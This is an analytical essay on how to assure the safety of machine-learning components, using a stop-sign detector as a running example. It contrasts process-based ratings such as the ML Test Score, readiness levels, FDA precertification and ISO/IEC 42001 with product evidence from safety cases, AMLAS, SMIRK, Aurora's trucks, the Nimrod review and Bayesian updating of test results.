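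A team can even earn a good score without running any of the six tests in the last two rows. Automating the other 22 would earn it 7 points for data, 4 for model development, 5 for infrastructure and 6 for monitoring, for a final score of 4. Breck and colleagues describe scores above 3 and up to 5 as strong levels of automated testing and monitoring, "appropriate for mission-critical systems". One of the 22, the integration test, involves checking that the pipeline produces a model that performs well, though a team may run it with a simpler model or part of the data. The final score would still be 4 without that test.

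"The ML Test Score" evaluates TFX, Google's platform for building training pipelines, by scoring a hypothetical system that uses it and follows its standard recommendations. The system already rates as "reasonably tested", although there is no trained model whose behaviour the rating could describe.

The rubric was clearly useful as a checklist. Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found that no test was in use at more than 80% of them. One team discovered a thousand-line file of untested code that produced its model's inputs. Another realised that it had no way to notice if its worldwide service was making poor predictions in a single country. Checks that inputs match between training and service were perhaps the most important, yet they were among the least common. Teams that worked only with images or sound felt that many of the data tests didn't apply to them, an objection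 that would also apply to a camera-based detector. Breck and colleagues replied that inspecting raw images can still reveal problems, such as a background that always accompanies the object.

### Readiness levels

NASA developed technology readiness levels in the 1980s to rate a technology's progress from idea to working equipment. They run from 1, where researchers have reported the basic principles, to 9, where the actual system has succeeded in missions. Oberkampf and colleagues regard them as a measure of product quality, designed with hardware in mind.

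Lavin and Renard (2020) adapted the idea in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*, and Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) developed it further in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*. Their scale has ten levels, from 0 to 9, and a project must pass a review to move up. A system made of several parts takes the level of its least advanced part. *RAIL* (2026) presents an automatic classifier of AI readiness levels.

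Reviews at the lower levels cover mathematical ideas, experiments, code and data plans, while levels 5 and 6 cover requirements, code quality, legal compliance and the handover from researchers to product engineers. This is mostly process evidence. At level 4, a team has to measure a prototype on real data, using figures such as the share of true cases it finds. Those figures are product evidence about the prototype, but the model that ships will probably be different.

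Levels 7 and 8 examine the trained model most directly. At level 7, engineers test critical scenarios and particular slices of the data, and they keep a fixed "golden dataset" for measuring each successive model. Lavin and colleagues recommend these tests partly because they reduce underspecification. At level 8, a panel reviews the evidence that the system meets each technical and product requirement, and the team can run the model in shadow mode. For the stop-sign detector, the panel would review the 1 in 1,000 limit and the tests behind it. However, the scale doesn't set that limit or the number of approaches a test must include, so the quality of a level 8 detector depends on its requirements and on how strict the panel was.

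Under this scheme, any change to a component in service sends it back to level 7 or earlier, so a retrained detector doesn't inherit its predecessor's level 9. Its ML Test Score would stay the same, because the automated tests are still in place. Level 9 covers deployment, with monitoring, maintenance and updates, but unlike NASA's level 9, it doesn't require a record of success in service.

In a sample card from Lavin and colleagues, a tool that helps pathologists examine brain tissue is at readiness level 4 of 9, although its accuracy on the five main brain cancers is above 97%. According to the card, images in use must come from exactly the same sensor as the training images, and a new imaging source means retraining the full model. For a hospital with a different scanner, this restriction could be more informative than the readiness level or the accuracy figure.

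### Checks against performance

No published study appears to have tested the ML Test Score or machine learning readiness levels by scoring many systems and then checking which ones made the most mistakes. Breck and colleagues say they calibrated their score bands against a number of Google's own systems and that the bands generally matched other qualitative perceptions of those systems. They report no error rates or failures, and the perceptions may have come from people who judged quality by the same practices that the rubric rewards. Lavin and colleagues illustrate their scale with projects that used it, which can show that the scale is workable but not that similar projects would have done worse without it.

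Such a study could follow the example of medicine, where PROBAST is a tool for rating the risk of bias in research that develops prediction models for patients. In a symposium abstract, Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2020) asked whether its ratings identify models that perform poorly on patients from other studies. Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues (2022) asked the same question for brain injuries in *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?* For the ML Test Score, researchers could take a group like the 36 Google teams and count each system's wrong predictions over the following year.

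Even a strong correlation would only show which teams tend to build better systems, not whether a particular model meets its requirement.

### The FDA's precertification pilot

Some ratings apply to a whole organisation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews new medical devices individually, but in July 2017 it began to explore whether a good appraisal of the company could replace part of that review. The companies made many kinds of medical software, not only learned components. The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes a plan in which companies with a "culture of quality and organizational excellence" would get faster product reviews and would then monitor their products in use.

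Appraisers examined, in person or remotely, twelve aspects of how companies worked, including leadership, staff, risk management, control of software versions, and verification. The FDA also collected 250 performance indicators and metrics and sorted them into nine categories, such as complaints, defects, security, and rollbacks to earlier versions. It found that indicators of how well a process worked over time were more informative than written procedures alone. The least mature companies could show that they followed their documented processes, while the most mature could point to occasions when an indicator had led them to improve a device.

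These indicators include product data, but it comes from devices already in use. For a new device, they are only the company's track record, like the previous stop-sign detector's service record.

Only nine companies took part in the FDA's pilot. US law requires federal agencies to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget before asking ten or more people or organisations the same questions, and the FDA kept the pilot below that number.

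The FDA planned to test the idea by preparing a mock application containing the company's appraisal and a streamlined review of the device, then comparing the resulting decision with that of a full review. The comparison would have been with regulators' judgements rather than patient outcomes, but it was still the most direct test of an organisational rating in any of these schemes. The agency first tried the approach on past applications. Reviewers could use a bare statement that a company had precertification, or a detailed report, but high-level summaries raised more questions than they answered. This suggests that process evidence may be hard to condense into a page.

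The FDA limited the tests on new applications to its route for new types of device, and with nine participants it had few devices to work with. Any approval would have created rules for every equivalent device, including those of companies outside the pilot. The agency couldn't require participants to supply more information than the law already demanded, and it struggled to reconcile what they volunteered. The first appraisals had no criteria fixed in advance, so their results were too vague for regulatory decisions. In September 2022 the FDA concluded that the approach was not practical under its existing powers and that a new one would need legislation.

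So the pilot ended without establishing whether well-run companies produce safer software. The FDA said it needed to do more work before it could identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. It also said that appraisals could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, which leaves open whether they could for some. It still believed that appraisals could shorten individual reviews by covering the practices that a company applies to all its products.

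### ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

Companies can already obtain a certificate for how they manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. The organisation sets a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside body then checks that the system is in place and working, and issues the certificate for a stated scope.

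An auditor might ask the brake supplier how it verifies its models and which criteria it applies. If the supplier has documented a limit of 1 miss in 1,000 and a procedure for testing against it, that counts in its favour. But the standard contains no such limit, and the auditor doesn't repeat the tests. The same certified company would supply both detectors A and B, even though one of them fails the requirement because of snow-covered signs.

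The EU's AI Act places its main technical requirements on each high-risk system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The company that provides the system has to declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 9 calls for tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance. The declared accuracy of one model says nothing definite about the next, so a provider needs product evidence to comply. (Most of these articles wouldn't apply directly to the stop-sign detector, since the Act leaves cars largely to the EU's vehicle approval rules.)

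The Act also regulates the process, including the handling of training data in Article 10 and a quality management system in Article 17. Like the ISO standard, it sets no numerical limit, and the word "appropriate" leaves much to judgement. For many high-risk systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself. A company might therefore have an outside auditor for its management system and only its own staff checking whether the model is accurate. Neither check is ideal, because the auditor doesn't examine the model and the staff have an interest in the result.

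Audits under other laws, such as Illinois's SB 315 (2026), produce process evidence about the developer if the auditors check whether it followed its own safety procedures. They produce product evidence if the auditors rerun tests on the released model, provided that the tests measure required behaviour.

### Disclaimers, claims and misreadings

Several of these scales come with warnings against treating them as proof. Oberkampf and colleagues give this warning repeatedly. They expect accuracy to improve as PCMM scores rise, but say there is "not a one-to-one correspondence". DO-178C similarly warns that a software level does not imply a failure rate. ISO/IEC 17021-1, which governs the bodies that certify management systems, forbids a certified company from using its certification mark on a product or in any way that suggests the product itself conforms.

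Others make the inference themselves, at least in their wording. Lavin and Renard describe their readiness levels as "a principled process to ensure robust systems". In their version a year later, Lavin and colleagues promised "robust, reliable, and responsible systems", and both papers call the approach "proven". Their more detailed discussion of level 9 makes a weaker claim, that no AI system can reliably go into service without thorough tests for changes in the data. It is easy to accept that such tests are necessary, but the abstract implies that following the process is sufficient.

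Breck and colleagues' rubric is harder to classify as a measure of process or product. They describe it as more concerned with "determining how reliable an ML system is" than with how to build one, which is a claim about the product. But their score bands refer to levels of testing and monitoring. Strictly, they call the testing appropriate for mission-critical systems, though a hurried reader could easily think they mean the system itself.

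One of the three founding premises of the FDA's pilot was that consistent and rigorous development processes result "in high quality, safe, and effective medical device software". By the end of the pilot, the agency said that appraisals "would not be sufficient to take the place of" clinical performance reviews for all moderate-risk devices. These positions are compatible, since the agency could start from a premise and then find its limits, but the report gives no evidence for the premise.

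Documented cases of readers making the inference on their own are rare. The clearest comes from Oberkampf and colleagues, who had watched people use the PCMM and report that users "commonly interpret" a rising score to mean that the predictions have become more accurate. They return to this confusion several times, but give no numbers and name no project. The mistake is understandable because, by their account, accuracy usually does improve with the score. Bishop, another expert, similarly complains that people treat compliance with IEC 61508 as enough to claim a failure rate, and also cites no particular case.

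Neither example involves a learned component. The PCMM was for physical simulations, and IEC 61508 is mainly about conventional systems. There seems to be no published account of a harmful decision based on an ML Test Score, a machine learning readiness level or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The mistake may be uncommon, but it would also be hard to observe, because a manager who treats a score as proof seldom writes that down and may not ask for the miss rate.

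Oberkampf and colleagues refused to build a maturity scale that included or implied whether a simulation was good enough for its purpose, though they expected some users to prefer one because it would make their decisions easier.

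## Complete assurance arguments

Unlike a maturity score, an assurance argument contains a claim that a component is good enough to use and the reasons for that claim. The top claim might be that the stop-sign detector is acceptably safe on one country's public roads. The developers divide it into smaller claims and keep dividing until a document such as a test report can support each one directly. When the top claim concerns safety, engineers call the argument a safety case.

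### Three meanings of "complete"

A team may call its safety case complete because every claim at the bottom has a document attached. Someone who knows nothing about stop signs could check this quickly. Suppose one claim is that the detector finds snow-covered signs, and the attached report shows that detector B found 400 out of 1,000. The claim would pass the check even though the result refutes it.

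The team may instead mean that the argument covers every known hazard, but which hazards are known depends on how thoroughly people have looked for them. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) mentions a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. After it went into use, its developers found a new hazard. The system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue on the accompanying map. A safety case that covered every hazard identified during design would have missed this one.

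The team may instead use "complete" to mean that the top claim is true. Good evidence for every part doesn't guarantee this. Suppose an argument needs 100 claims to be true, and the evidence makes each of them 99% likely. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real doubts often overlap, which raises the figure, and a system may still be safe when a minor claim is false.

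UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and similar products, requires a safety case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) cite it, in a set of argument templates written for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, as an example of standards that set high-level objectives without prescribing how to meet them. Reviewers therefore have to judge the argument, including whether it is valid, meaning that its claim must be true whenever the sub-claims and evidence supporting it are true.

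For example, suppose the stop-sign team makes these sub-claims:

1. The detector misses at most 1 sign in 1,000 in dry weather.
2. It misses at most 1 in 1,000 in rain.
3. The operating domain contains only dry weather and rain.

Together, the three sub-claims establish that the detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 across the domain. Without the third, which excludes fog from the domain, the argument is invalid because the detector might fail in fog. A reviewer can spot this gap by reading the argument, but can't learn from reading it that the country has foggy valleys, which would make the third sub-claim false, or that the rain tests reused training photographs.

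Bloomfield and colleagues use the term "side claim" for a statement that justifies the step from the evidence to the claim. They say that outlines of a case often omit side claims for brevity, but that developers need to state and justify them in a real application. They also distinguish two kinds of objection, or "defeater". A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as detector B's result on snow. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as the discovery that training photographs got into the test set.

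### How AMLAS arranges the evidence

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives developers a six-stage process for building a safety case for a learned component. Developers finish each stage by filling in a ready-made pattern of claims. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with their own stop-sign detector for use on British roads.

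| Stage | What the developers do | Paterson and colleagues' example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet | Detect stop signs in 95% of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres |
| 2. Requirements | Translate these into measurable requirements for the model | A mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
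| 3. Data | Set requirements for the data, collect them and check them | German photographs, after removal of signs that British roads don't have |
| 4. Learning | Train candidate models and choose one | Pick the best balance between missed signs and false reports |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model on data its developers haven't used, and prove properties where possible | Find the density of fog at which the model fails |
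| 6. Deployment | Test the model again on the real hardware and plan how to monitor it | Repeat the tests after compressing the model for the car's computer |

(Mean average precision combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its reports are right and how accurately it locates the signs.)

The safety case depends on the claim that the model satisfies its safety requirements. Developers divide this into one claim for each performance or robustness requirement and support each with verification results. Hawkins and colleagues keep the arguments about data and learning separate from these claims, attaching them to the side of the diagram at "assurance claim points" marked with black squares. They explain that verification evidence demonstrates that the model meets its requirements, while the side arguments give confidence in the data and the development process.

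Part of the data argument covers the verification data and so backs up the test results. The rest covers the training data, claiming that the data requirements are sufficient to make it *possible* to develop a model that meets the safety requirements. The pipeline that produced detectors A and B could satisfy this limited claim, since one of them does meet the requirement. The test results would still support the main claim without the argument about training data, though with less confidence. If the test results were removed instead, the case would show only that somebody could have trained a good model.

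AMLAS doesn't fully separate process evidence from product evidence. The verification argument also needs claims that the testers worked independently of the developers, that the test data are sufficient and that the test equipment represents the real platform. Most of the evidence for these claims would be the same for any detector from the pipeline. The learning argument includes product evidence in the form of the chosen model's results on the internal test data. These results are weaker evidence than the verification results because the developers used them to choose the model.

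A case with this structure can have sound evidence for every claim and still start from a requirement that doesn't express what the car needs. Paterson and colleagues' detector must find signs in 95% of frames. If the 95% is averaged over all frames, a detector could meet the requirement while completely missing 20 signs in every 1,000, twenty times the brake supplier's limit, as long as it found the others in 97% of their frames (0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.951). Another of their requirements allows a false stop sign in up to 1% of frames. A camera taking 30 frames a second could then produce a false sign about every three seconds, and the car would be usable only if a later component filtered them out.

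AMLAS requires developers to support a separate claim that the model's requirements faithfully express the system's. The usual evidence is expert review or simulation. Paterson and colleagues consider it an open question how to choose precise measures for safety requirements and how to justify data requirements on safety grounds.

### Sorting the evidence in SMIRK

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS to a working system, whereas Paterson and colleagues' detector is only an illustration. They published the whole safety case with the code and data. SMIRK brakes a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. A radar detects an object on a collision course, and a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters classifies it as a person or not from camera images. The car is simulated, and the scenarios are limited to rural roads with one object in each.

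AMLAS prescribes 34 items for a safety case. The swap test sorts SMIRK's as follows:

| Items | Number | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and descriptions of the system, its component and its environment | 6 | Define the claim |
| Argument patterns, and the arguments made from them | 12 | Connect claims to evidence |
| The trained model | 1 | The product itself |
| Review of the model's requirements; data requirements and their justification; development data; data generation log; data checks; model development log | 7 | Process |
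| Internal test data; verification data; verification log; driving scenarios for system tests | 4 | Process, as backing for test results |
| Internal test results; verification results; system test results; log of erroneous behaviour | 4 | Product |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, the development log records a setting chosen for this particular model, which could change if the team retrained the network from new random starting values. Apart from that setting and the model file, 30 of the 34 items would stay much the same after retraining. The other four record how this network behaved.

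A reviewer who kept only those four would not know what to compare the results with, so the requirements have to stay too. They allow the network to miss pedestrians within 50 metres at most 7% of the time, and to report a nonexistent pedestrian in at most 0.1% of images.

With only the results and requirements, the reviewer still could not tell which results to believe. The team set the network's confidence threshold, the level of certainty at which it reports a pedestrian, to 0.448 because that value gave a false-report rate of 0.1% on 27,843 validation images. The network was therefore certain to meet that requirement on those images. The verification data provide a real test because the team never used them in development. Engineers from Infotiv, a company that took no part in building the network, led that testing. Both facts come from the verification log, which is process evidence.

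Borg and colleagues count a detection as correct if the area shared by the network's box and the true box around the pedestrian is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. In two of their examples the ratios are only 0.3 and 0.4, so the detections count as false positives. But both images contain a pedestrian, and braking would be right if that person were on a collision course. More errors of this kind would not necessarily mean more needless braking, which is why the team also tested the whole system.

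The system tests used 38 scenarios, 25 with a pedestrian and 13 with an object such as a cone or a cube. The team chose the 25 from 2,430 possible combinations of distance, speed, crossing angle and other conditions, so that every pair of conditions would appear together at least once. It then planned to run each scenario again with its numbers varied at random by up to 10%, making 50 runs with a pedestrian. Tests like these are better for finding faults than for measuring rare failures. Even if the car braked in all 50 runs and they were a random sample of real situations, the failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%, by the formula for failure-free tests.

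They exposed a fault in SMIRK's other network, which rejects images unlike the training data so that the car won't brake for something unfamiliar. The network was highly unreliable on close-up images, so the team used it only for objects at least 10 metres away. Records of how carefully the team had trained the network could not have shown this weakness.

A reviewer should question the gap between SMIRK's top-level requirement and the requirements for its network. The system must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, but the network may miss 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and must identify those within 80 metres with 93% accuracy. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, although they also report checking it empirically. The gap may be harmless, because the camera takes ten images a second and the system gets several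 chances to see each person. They therefore also require that, in 99% of runs of five images, the network miss the pedestrian at most once. A network that missed 7% of images at random would manage this in only about 96% of runs, so SMIRK's network must either miss fewer than 7% or have its misses spread more evenly than chance would spread them.

Borg and colleagues claim to have sufficient evidence for the machine learning in SMIRK, but they also say that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The two statements are consistent because the safety case covers only a simulated car in a very restricted domain. They found that even this domain produced a large safety case. They also warn that simulated data limit the value of the negative examples (images without a pedestrian), and that the whole team has to agree on the trade-offs in the formula for choosing between models. Anyone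 who moved SMIRK onto a real road could reuse the argument patterns but would need new data and new test results.

### Aurora's readiness percentage

Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, used a safety case to decide when to remove its human drivers. The top claim in the framework it published in 2021 is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The five supporting claims are that the vehicles are proficient in normal driving, fail-safe when something breaks, continuously improving, and resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and that the company is trustworthy.

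Aurora also distinguishes product evidence from process evidence, and its five claims need different mixtures of the two. Driving tests can show whether a truck is proficient, but they can't show that a company is trustworthy, because that depends on how its people report problems and who has the authority to stop a launch.

Aurora reported its progress with an Autonomy Readiness Measure, which was 93% in January 2024 and 97% in October 2024. The figure is a weighted measure of how complete the claims were in the safety case for Aurora's first commercial route, between Dallas and Houston, so "complete" has its first meaning here. It doesn't measure the share of journeys that a truck could finish safely, or the probability that the top claim was true.

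Claims differ from points in Google's ML Test Score, which a team earns whatever the test result. If Aurora counted a claim as complete only when the evidence supported it, a failed driving test would have held down the completion percentage. But a reader who doesn't know how the claims were weighted can't tell whether the missing 3% in October 2024 was paperwork or the truck's response to a burst tyre. Aurora published a separate performance indicator, based on how many miles its trucks could drive without roadside help, which is much closer to product evidence.

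Aurora planned to start driverless deliveries by the end of 2024, but postponed them and began in late April 2025. In May it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck manufacturer PACCAR, but maintained that the trucks didn't need one to operate safely. By October 2025 it reported more than 100,000 driverless miles and no collisions attributable to its system.

This record is favourable product evidence, but it is limited. By the formula for failure-free tests, 100,000 miles without a collision show at 95% confidence that the collision rate is below about one in 33,000 miles. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, a developer would need a few million miles to show that its system matches human drivers even on reported crashes. Those figures cover all vehicles, and heavy trucks on motorways may differ. The company also decides which collisions are attributable to its system,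 and later software may behave differently from the version that drove the first miles. The record so far is consistent with the top claim but much too short to confirm it.

### Inferring safety from compliance

Aurora's framework combines claims about driving with claims about the company, but some arguments rely only on the developer's conduct. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and classifies the arguments found in them. In a "guideline-based argument", developers show that their system complies with a recognised safety framework and infer that its risk is acceptable. The paper's example has two premises, that System X adheres to the framework and that "no system that follows this framework poses unacceptable risks".

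Lee and colleagues classify this reasoning as deductive, and it is valid, so if both premises are true, System X doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. An auditor can support the first premise by examining the developer's records, and the conclusion then depends almost entirely on the second.

The second premise, as written, covers every compliant system, so one unsafe compliant system refutes it. Detectors A and B both comply with any framework that considers only data, code, settings and staff, but only one meets the stop-sign requirement. The premise is therefore false for all such frameworks.

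A developer could use a weaker premise, for example that at least 99% of compliant systems pose an acceptable risk. To show this at 95% confidence, researchers would need a random sample of 299 compliant systems, all of which pose an acceptable risk. They would also need product evidence about each system to determine whether its risk was acceptable. The studies of conventional software fell far short of these requirements.

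The framework could instead require a performance test in which a detector must find 2,995 signs in a row under realistic conditions. The second premise would then be much more plausible, although a detector at the limit would still pass 5% of the time. The inference from compliance would work because compliance would include a test result for the installed model. A reviewer should therefore ask to see that result, since the certificate only summarizes it.

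Defining "acceptable" as "compliant with the framework" would also make the premise true. A regulator may have good reasons to do this, because companies need to know in advance what the law requires. But "the system is acceptable" then means only that it complies, which provides no new information about how often the detector misses signs.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty. They describe compliance as a proxy for acceptable safety, used to gain institutional acceptance and make audits easier rather than to show that new technical risk has been reduced. They also say that deductive reasoning needs stable premises and is rarely enough for emergent or probabilistic behaviour. Yet they include the guideline-based argument among their reusable types without saying what evidence would support its second premise.

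The same gap appears in their example of deductive reasoning about an AI system that evaluates documents. The system has documented approval, passes its fairness and robustness tests with over 95% success, lets only approved users change the model, and detects and logs incidents within 24 hours. The conclusion is that the system is acceptable and safe. Only the tests concern the model's behaviour, and they leave room for failures in nearly 5% of cases. The conclusion also requires the premise that a system with these four properties is safe enough for its job, which depends on what happens to the people whose documents are among the failures.

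This kind of reasoning is common. Lee and colleagues list about twenty studies as clear examples of arguments from conformance, a category that also includes arguments from reliability engineering, and they infer such arguments in dozens more. Their count doesn't measure how often these arguments led to unsafe systems.

Bloomfield and colleagues are more cautious about what the development process can show. Their template for a camera-based sensor has one branch for real and simulated trials and another for the development lifecycle. The lifecycle branch covers whether the algorithm is suitable, the tools are trustworthy, the data are adequate and the training process is sound. They suggest this branch might supply a prior belief about the sensor, which the trials then confirm or revise.

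A side claim has to justify combining the two branches, and Bloomfield and colleagues call it "extremely important and technically challenging". Their list of defeaters includes the lack of validated models for inferring a sensor's reliability, for which they suggest more sophisticated models and further research. So they don't infer safety from compliance alone, but they leave open how much a good process should count. An argument with a complete lifecycle branch but an undeveloped side claim would still lack its most important step.

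Even the lifecycle branch includes a claim about the product as well as the process. The claim about training is that the developers defined an adequate process, competent staff followed it, and it produced the right results. Records of procedures and qualifications can support the first two parts, but only tests of the trained model can support the third. A reviewer who accepts the whole claim based on the records alone has no evidence for the part about the product.

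### Fallacies that a finished document can hide

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, collected such mistakes from general works on reasoning and from real safety arguments. They wrote for safety engineers without training in logic. Several of their categories are easy to illustrate with the stop-sign detector:

| Fallacy | How it might appear |
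|---|---|
| Omission of key evidence | The claim that the detector finds signs cites a data audit and a code review, but no miss rate |
| Unrepresentative sample | All the test photographs come from drives between April and November |
| Arguing from ignorance | Nobody has reported a missed sign, so the detector has missed none |
| Fallacious composition | The detector and the brake code each pass their own tests, so the car will stop in time |
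| Appeal to common practice | Other teams also split one set of photographs into training and test sets |
| Circular argument | The framework is adequate because compliant systems are safe, and they are safe because they comply |

Each of these flaws could appear in an assurance case in which every claim has a document attached, and most are hard to see from the diagram. A reviewer can notice that the miss rate is missing by comparing the wording of the claim with the title of the report beneath it, but has to know something about winter roads to see what is wrong with the photographs.

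An argument from compliance commits the first fallacy, omitting key evidence, if the developers leave out the premise that compliant systems are safe. Stating the premise makes the argument valid but leaves the premise unsupported. Stating it is still better, even though the argument proves no more, because a reviewer can see which premise to challenge.

The best-documented example of people trusting a poor safety case comes from military aviation. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Investigators concluded that fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot pipe. BAE Systems had prepared the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

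The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to examine how this had happened. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he found that BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified" when it presented the work to its customer, who believed the task was properly finished. By his account, those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case largely as a paperwork exercise. He concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

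The assumption that the aircraft was safe rested on its 30-year service record. Such a record is normally good evidence, but engineers had added in-flight refuelling equipment during those years, and a record from before a modification is weaker evidence about the modified aircraft. The same is true of a detector's record from before retraining.

The Nimrod safety case shows that people can accept a document because it exists and has passed through the expected stages, even when it records unfinished work. It wasn't complete in any of the three senses, so it doesn't show that a thorough argument can mislead careful readers. The evidence also comes from a single accident, examined in hindsight, and the failures involved the conduct of particular organisations as well as the method. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and renaming them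 "risk cases", so that the people who write them would concentrate on what could go wrong and stop assuming that the aircraft was safe.

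## Combining the two kinds of evidence

Bloomfield and colleagues left open how much a good development process should add to an assessor's confidence in a sensor. Probability theory gives a way to calculate this for the stop-sign detector, as long as someone can express that confidence as a number.

### Revising a belief with test results

Suppose an assessor thinks the detector is either good or bad. A good detector misses 1 sign in 1,000, which just meets the requirement, and a bad one misses 1 in 100. The assessor reads the data audit, the code reviews and the training records, and uses them to estimate the prior probability that the detector is good. The team then tests the detector on 500 varied signs, and it finds them all.

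A good detector has a 60.6% chance of doing this (0.999⁵⁰⁰), and a bad one has a 0.66% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰). The clean run is therefore about 92 times as likely to come from a good detector. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities, the assessor multiplies the prior odds by that ratio. For a good detector with miss rate *g*, a bad one with miss rate *b*, and *n* approaches without a miss,

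$$\frac{P(\text{good after the tests})}{P(\text{bad after the tests})}=\frac{P(\text{good before})}{P(\text{bad before})}\times\left(\frac{1-g}{1-b}\right)^n$$

A prior of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The test results raise these to about 830 to 1, a probability of 0.999. An assessor who found the records less convincing and started from a prior of 0.5 would reach 0.989.

| Prior probability that the detector is good | After 500 clean approaches, if bad means 1 miss in 100 | After 500 clean approaches, if bad means 1 miss in 500 |
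|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.937 |
| 0.5 | 0.989 | 0.623 |
| 0.1 | 0.911 | 0.155 |

If a bad detector misses 1 sign in 100, a clean test run is enough to convince even a very sceptical assessor. In the last column, a bad detector misses only 1 sign in 500 and has a 37% chance of passing. A clean run is then only 1.65 times as likely from a good detector as from a bad one, so the two kinds of assessor still disagree afterwards. Process evidence matters most when there are too few tests to tell an acceptable detector from a slightly unacceptable one.

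More testing also settles this case. A good detector misses about 30 signs in 30,000 approaches, and a bad one misses about 60. If the team counts exactly 30 misses, the odds that the detector is good increase about 10,000-fold, and assessors who initially put the probability that it is good at 0.5 and 0.9 both end above 0.999.

### What a clean run leaves unchanged

Detectors A and B came from the same pipeline, but A finds signs by their outline and B by their lettering. On snow-free roads, each misses 0.4 signs per 1,000, so a run with no misses is equally likely from either and the likelihood ratio is 1. An assessor who gave the installed detector a 0.3 chance of being the outline kind should still give it 0.3 after 500 or 500,000 snow-free approaches without a miss.

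Testing on five snow-covered signs would be far more informative. Detector A finds all five 77% of the time and detector B about 1% of the time, so a detector that found all five would raise the assessor's belief from 0.3 to 0.97. Without such signs, the assessor's belief about performance in snow depends entirely on process evidence, which is a poor guide here because of underspecification.

Process evidence also supports the test results. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the test photographs leaked into the training set, and that any detector would pass a leaked test. A good detector then passes the 500 approaches with probability 0.9 × 0.606 + 0.1 = 0.646, and a bad one with probability 0.106. The ratio of these probabilities falls from 92 to 6, so an assessor who started with a 0.5 probability that the detector is good ends at 0.86. If a log reduces the suspected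 chance of a leak to 1%, the ratio rises to 37 and the final probability to 0.97.

A longer clean run doesn't remove this doubt. A detector that misses 1 sign in 1,000 completes 5,000 approaches without a miss less than 1% of the time, so a leak becomes the more likely explanation, and the assessor's belief ends at 0.51, almost where it began. Similarly, Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that when they allowed for doubt about whether test results are independent, the most cautious justifiable confidence in the software rose as the run of successes grew, then fell towards zero. An unreliable classifier can succeed many times in a row while driving conditions stay easy.

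### Where the prior comes from

The main objection to this method is that an assessor who starts at 0.9 has to justify that figure, and for learned components there is very little evidence for it.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes what a justification would look like. The assessor would estimate what fraction of earlier systems that passed similar verification proved free of safety faults after long use, then lower the figure somewhat in case the records are unreliable. A maker of brake controllers might have such a history, but the maker of a new detector usually doesn't, and even a long record for an earlier detector covers a different set of parameters.

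The supplier could build a record by training many detectors and testing each one. Suppose a detector is good if it misses at most 1 sign in 10,000, which is stricter than the actual requirement and leaves some margin. By the formula for failure-free tests, the supplier would need 29 detectors, all of them good, to show at 95% confidence that at least 90% of the pipeline's detectors are good. Showing that each detector is good takes about 30,000 approaches without a miss. The supplier could reuse the same recorded approaches for all 29, but it would still need ten times as many as it needs to test the installed detector against the actual requirement.

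Without a record, assessors can ask experts. Salako and Muhammad point to formal methods of eliciting expert judgement, which US nuclear regulators have used. They also list evidence that experts might consider, including the team's competence, its engineering process and its results on comparable systems. They say the elicitation methods aim to make judgements transparent and less biased, and don't recover a prior that exists objectively. Two competent assessors might therefore justify priors of 0.5 and 0.9 from the same evidence. Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation with each value to see whether the conclusion changes.

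Frank Knight (1921) distinguished decisions under risk, where people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, from decisions under uncertainty, where they don't. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) use this distinction to argue that safety assurance should help people make decisions under risk and avoid decisions under uncertainty. An assessor who invents a prior makes a decision under uncertainty look like one under risk.

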